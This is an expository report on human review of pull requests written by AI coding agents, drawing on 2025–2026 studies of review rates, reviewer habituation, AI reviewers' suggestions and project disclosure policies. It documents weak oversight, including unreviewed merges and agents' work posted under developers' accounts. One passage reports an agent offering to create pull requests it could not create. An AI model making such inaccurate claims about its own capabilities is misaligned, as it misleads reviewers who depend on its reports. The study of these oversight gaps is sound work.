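In the experiments on approval screens, participants had to look at each proposal and respond to it. On GitHub, a pull request can sit unread for months, or the developer who launched the agent can merge it a minute after it opens. GitHub records comments, approvals and merges, but not who read the code.

### What a maintainer receives

An agent's pull request has the same parts as a person's: a diff, a description and the results of the automatic checks. The agent writes both the code and the description, and a maintainer (someone who looks after a project) decides whether to merge the request. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that bots have opened pull requests for years, but agents' requests can be much broader, up to entire new features. Some agents respond to review comments with a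 new commit and a reply.

Other AI systems may have commented on a pull request before the maintainer reviews it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers wrote an average of 29.6 tokens for each line of human-written code they commented on, while human reviewers wrote 4.1. The AI comments often had a severity label and a title, cited a linter rule, and listed other files to update. In the 100 comments the researchers read, people and AI raised similar problems and proposed similar fixes, so much of the extra text was in how the AI presented its feedback.

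A maintainer may not realise that an agent wrote the code, because some agents open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor do this, while Copilot, Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin use their own bot accounts.

### How the AIDev dataset finds these requests

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses a dataset called AIDev. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, built it by searching GitHub for marks that five agents leave:

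| Agent | Mark | Pull requests found by 22 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starting with `codex/` | 411,621 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account | 24,893 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starting with `copilot/`, and Copilot's account | 16,531 |
| Cursor | Branch name starting with `cursor/` | 1,981 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 1,509 |

Developers can remove the mark by renaming the branch or deleting the co-author line, so these counts don't reliably measure how much people used each agent. Unmarked agent work can also end up in the human comparison group. A later team checked AIDev's sample of human pull requests and removed 1,044 that bots or agents had written.

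The dataset has since grown to 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *AIDev* (2026). Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) attributes 21,799 of these (65%) to Codex and only 459 to Claude Code. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025 and the subset ends on 30 July, so most of it shows how people handled Codex in its first 11 weeks.

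Li and colleagues found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, but reviewed and merged Codex's requests faster than people's. The merge rates in AIDev are for agents from early and mid-2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often maintainers accept agents' work today.

### Who reviewed them

In May 2026, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, reported who had reviewed the 33,596 pull requests. They also compared agents' and people's requests within the same repositories, for the projects where AIDev had both. As shares of all the pull requests in each group, their counts are:

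| | All agents' requests | Agents' requests, shared repositories | People's requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 20,621 (61.4%) | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| Only AI reviewed | 7,625 (22.7%) | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
| AI and people reviewed | 4,034 (12.0%) | 2,344 (24.4%) | 798 (14.3%) |
| Only people reviewed | 1,316 (3.9%) | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |

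Most of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. AI systems alone reviewed 58.8% of the 12,975 that had one, and AI systems wrote 71.6% of the review comments. A person visibly took part in reviewing only 5,350 pull requests, or 15.9% of the total.

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' requests and 30.8% of people's requests, counting requests with no review in the total. Subtracting these repositories from the full set leaves 23,980 agents' requests in other projects, of which 17,840 (74.4%) had no recorded review. Whether people reviewed a request seems to have depended more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the code, although Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

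In the shared repositories, 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of their comments on pull requests written by people.

### What a merge or a comment can show

A merge shows that somebody with write access, or an automatic rule, let the code in, but not how much of it anyone read. Comments are only slightly better evidence of review. Duma and colleagues counted a comment as human review unless it was a command to an agent or other automation, so "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks" counted too. They tried to separate such remarks from real assessments of the code but couldn't do so reliably. Even by this broad definition, human review made up only 18% of the comments on agents' pull requests.

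The lack of a recorded review is also weak evidence that nobody read the code. A maintainer can read a diff carefully, find nothing wrong and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, which could include some that a person had silently approved. A developer who uses Claude Code or Codex may also have read the changes in an editor before opening the pull request. The 61.4% covers unmerged pull requests as well as merged ones, including those that maintainers ignored or turned down.

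Other definitions give different results for the same 33,596 requests. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 24.2% received a formal review and 39.7% drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. The second figure includes developers' comments on pull requests they asked Copilot to write, because Copilot is the author, but excludes their comments on pull requests they asked Codex to write, because the developer's own account is the author.

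Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, show how much this can matter. They collected the pull requests of 2,860 repositories that had both agents' and people's work, and looked at which humans had taken part in the discussion of merged requests. They treated the developer who launched an agent as the author. These are averages across projects:

| People who took part | Agents' requests | People's requests |
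|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Suppose the agent is the real author and the developer who launched it is a reviewer. Then the share of agents' requests with a reviewer is

40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8 = 65.5%

which is well above the 48% of people's requests that involved someone besides the author. If the agent is just a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and the share falls to

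4.6 + 20.8 = 25.4%

or about half the figure for people's requests. For oversight, the answer depends on what the developer did. Someone who set a task and read the result closely has given the code a second look, but they may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task, because they wrote the instructions.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that practice was changing quickly. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no recorded human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for people's requests. (The 34.5% in the table is higher because it covers the whole period and gives every project equal weight.) The typical time to merge an agent's request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. The 61.4% from AIDev is therefore probably also out of date, at least for projects like these.

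People don't necessarily review agents' pull requests more carefully as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents in the AIDev dataset. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell over the same months, so these reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall.

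Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains why reviewers approved more and commented less, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But better code could produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find less to object to will also approve more and comment less. The agents were updated during those months, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. They also report that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as time passes.

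### Suggestions from AI reviewers

AI systems that comment on pull requests often propose specific edits in the same suggested-change format that people use. In March 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported on 278,790 inline review conversations from 300 established open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

A suggestion counted as adopted only if a later commit changed the same line and brought it closer to the suggested code than to the original, the change survived later commits, and the project merged the pull request. A good suggestion on an abandoned pull request therefore counted as not adopted. But the same criteria applied to people's suggestions, so they can't easily explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

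AI reviewers made up for the low rate with volume:

adopted suggestions from AI = 88,011 × 0.166 ≈ 14,600

adopted suggestions from people = 25,673 × 0.565 ≈ 14,500

AI and human reviewers contributed about the same number of edits, but developers didn't adopt about 73,400 suggestions from AI, compared with 11,200 from people. Many of those AI suggestions probably went unread, since 85–87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment.

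Developers adopted 16.7% of AI suggestions about defects and 53.7% of human ones, and the gap was similar for general code improvements, so the subject of the suggestions doesn't account for the difference. The human reviews do go back further, to 2022, while the AI reviews start only when each tool gained the abilities of an agent. Also, 99.4% of the AI reviews were of human-written code, so the 16.6% is little evidence of how well one AI reviews another's work.

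Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that somebody had answered but not adopted. In 28.7% of these cases the suggestion was wrong, and in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem another way. Others were unnecessary, clashed with the project's design or had to wait for later work. In one case, an AI reviewer warned that a missing prefix on a name would break the build. A contributor replied that the build was fine because another part of the project already dealt with the name.

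Developers left five out of six of these suggestions unused, even though they had the same placement as B-Assist's, which engineers accepted 74.56% of the time in interviews. Better placement can't correct a wrong suggestion, but it may still have helped in the 24.0% of cases where developers chose a different fix, since the comment could have drawn their attention to a real problem. The 383 cases can't show why developers left many suggestions unanswered.

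When people reviewed agents' code, their conversations were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code. This is weak evidence of closer scrutiny, because conversations about human-written code averaged only 1.76 comments, which makes the increase about a fifth of a comment. Part of the increase may come from agents replying to feedback that a human author would have handled with a new commit and no reply. In one exchange, an agent offered to create pull requests, which it couldn't do, and the reviewer wrote another comment to complain. Questions meant to understand the change made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on people's code.

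### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are much stricter with AI-written code than these records suggest. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of practitioners had lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests, 24.3% had the same trust and 10.9% had more. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten such requests.

When doubts were unresolved, 43.9% of reviewers would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for one written by a person. Only 5.5% would approve the AI-written change and record their doubt, compared with 19.8% for a person's.

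Respondents also had different standards for approving human-written and AI-written code. For human-written code, the most common answer was tests that covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-written code, 23.8% chose tests, while 55.2% said they needed to reason through the critical cases themselves. This is a sensible standard, given how many people missed silent defects in code that had passed its checks. But respondents didn't report using more methods to check AI-written code. They chose an average of 2.90 methods from a list, compared with 3.03 for human-written code. They put more weight on running or inspecting tests for AI-written code, and less on trusting or questioning the author.

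A companion paper on the same survey looked at triage, the decision about which pull requests deserve a reviewer's time. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked how likely respondents were to accept a change that had passed the automatic checks, without asking for more explanation. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
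|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency (code that runs at the same time) | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The type of change affected respondents' willingness to accept it more than whether an AI or a person wrote it. They were far more willing to accept an AI's cleanup than a person's security change. The gap between AI and human authors was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Passing tests are weak evidence that behaviour is unchanged, because they may not cover everything the old code did.

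Of the respondents, 66.5% wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its checks or tests before they started reviewing it, and 56.9% wanted a clear description. They were most likely to postpone or skip requests with vague, generic AI-written descriptions (64.9%). Only 19.2% said they applied the same entry criteria to everyone.

The order of the questions probably exaggerated these differences. Respondents always answered about human-written code first and AI-written code second, which made the comparison obvious and may have encouraged them to change their answer. The wording of the triage questions also differed, as the AI version asked about additional *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps in the triage table as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. Asking half of the respondents about AI-written code first would have shown how much the order mattered.

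### Why stated strictness and recorded behaviour differ

Part of the explanation is that the survey counted people, while the repository studies counted pull requests. Li and colleagues describe a developer who used an agent to open 164 pull requests in three days, almost as many as the 176 the developer had written without one in three years. If that developer merged all 164 without reading them, a repository dataset would include 164 unreviewed pull requests, but a survey would include only one response.

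The survey was also unlikely to reach such a person. Rahman and colleagues invited reviewers who had posted a review comment in an AIDev project with at least 500 stars, which excluded anyone who always merged without commenting. They found others through large, established projects and LinkedIn. The repository studies include much smaller projects, with as few as ten stars in Agarwal's sample.

A developer working alone has nobody to ask for a review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) argues that AIDev's 100-star filter removes single-author repositories. It may remove most of them, but projects with several contributors can still let each person merge their own agent's work. Many of the survey's concerns hardly apply then, because the developer knows who gave the agent its instructions and who will maintain the code, and may have watched the agent write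 it.

Some strict reviewers may have added to the number of unreviewed requests. If a maintainer sees a vague description and decides not to spend time on the change, the request stays open or gets closed without a review. Duma counts that request the same way as one that somebody merged without reading. Such requests can't explain Agarwal's figures, which cover only merged code.

There is probably also a real gap between what people say and do. Only 19.7% of respondents said they were likely to accept an AI's refactoring without more explanation. Yet in projects that sometimes merged without review, Agarwal and colleagues found no recorded human review for 41% of agents' merged refactorings, 69% of their merged test changes and 25% of their merged bug fixes. Some of these changes may have been reviewed off the record, and many were merged in 2025, before practice tightened. A better test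 would compare people's survey answers with their own review histories, which an anonymous survey can't do.

### Rules on disclosure and sign-off

Some projects have policies on AI-written contributions. Hora and Robbes found such policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, according to Rahman and colleagues' summary, and 78% of the policies allowed AI assistance. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), they report that 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI and 74% required a person to be involved.

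Some disclosure rules can be hard to follow because they apply only when the AI's part was "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful", and don't define the word. Two people who used an agent in the same way could, in good faith, disagree about whether they have to disclose it.

A later analysis of 281 policies, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), found that 67.3% called for a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or answering questions about the code. But only 43.4% stated that the contributor was responsible for the submission, and the rest didn't mention responsibility.

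Rahman and colleagues' survey suggests that a name alone wouldn't satisfy many reviewers. For pull requests written by AI, 33.9% of respondents most wanted a statement from the contributor that they could explain and maintain the change, compared with 16.3% for pull requests written by a person. Similar shares most wanted a named maintenance owner (12.6% and 13.8%). An agent could also write the contributor's statement, so a reviewer who doubts it has to ask the contributor a question about the code.

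GitHub doesn't count approval from the person who gave Copilot the task. The software enforces this rule, which makes it stricter than a written promise. But the rule can't make a second person read the diff, and it has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals. It also works only if GitHub can identify Copilot as the author. When Codex or Claude Code opens a pull request under a developer's account, the only signs of an agent may be the branch name, the co-author line or the developer's disclosure.
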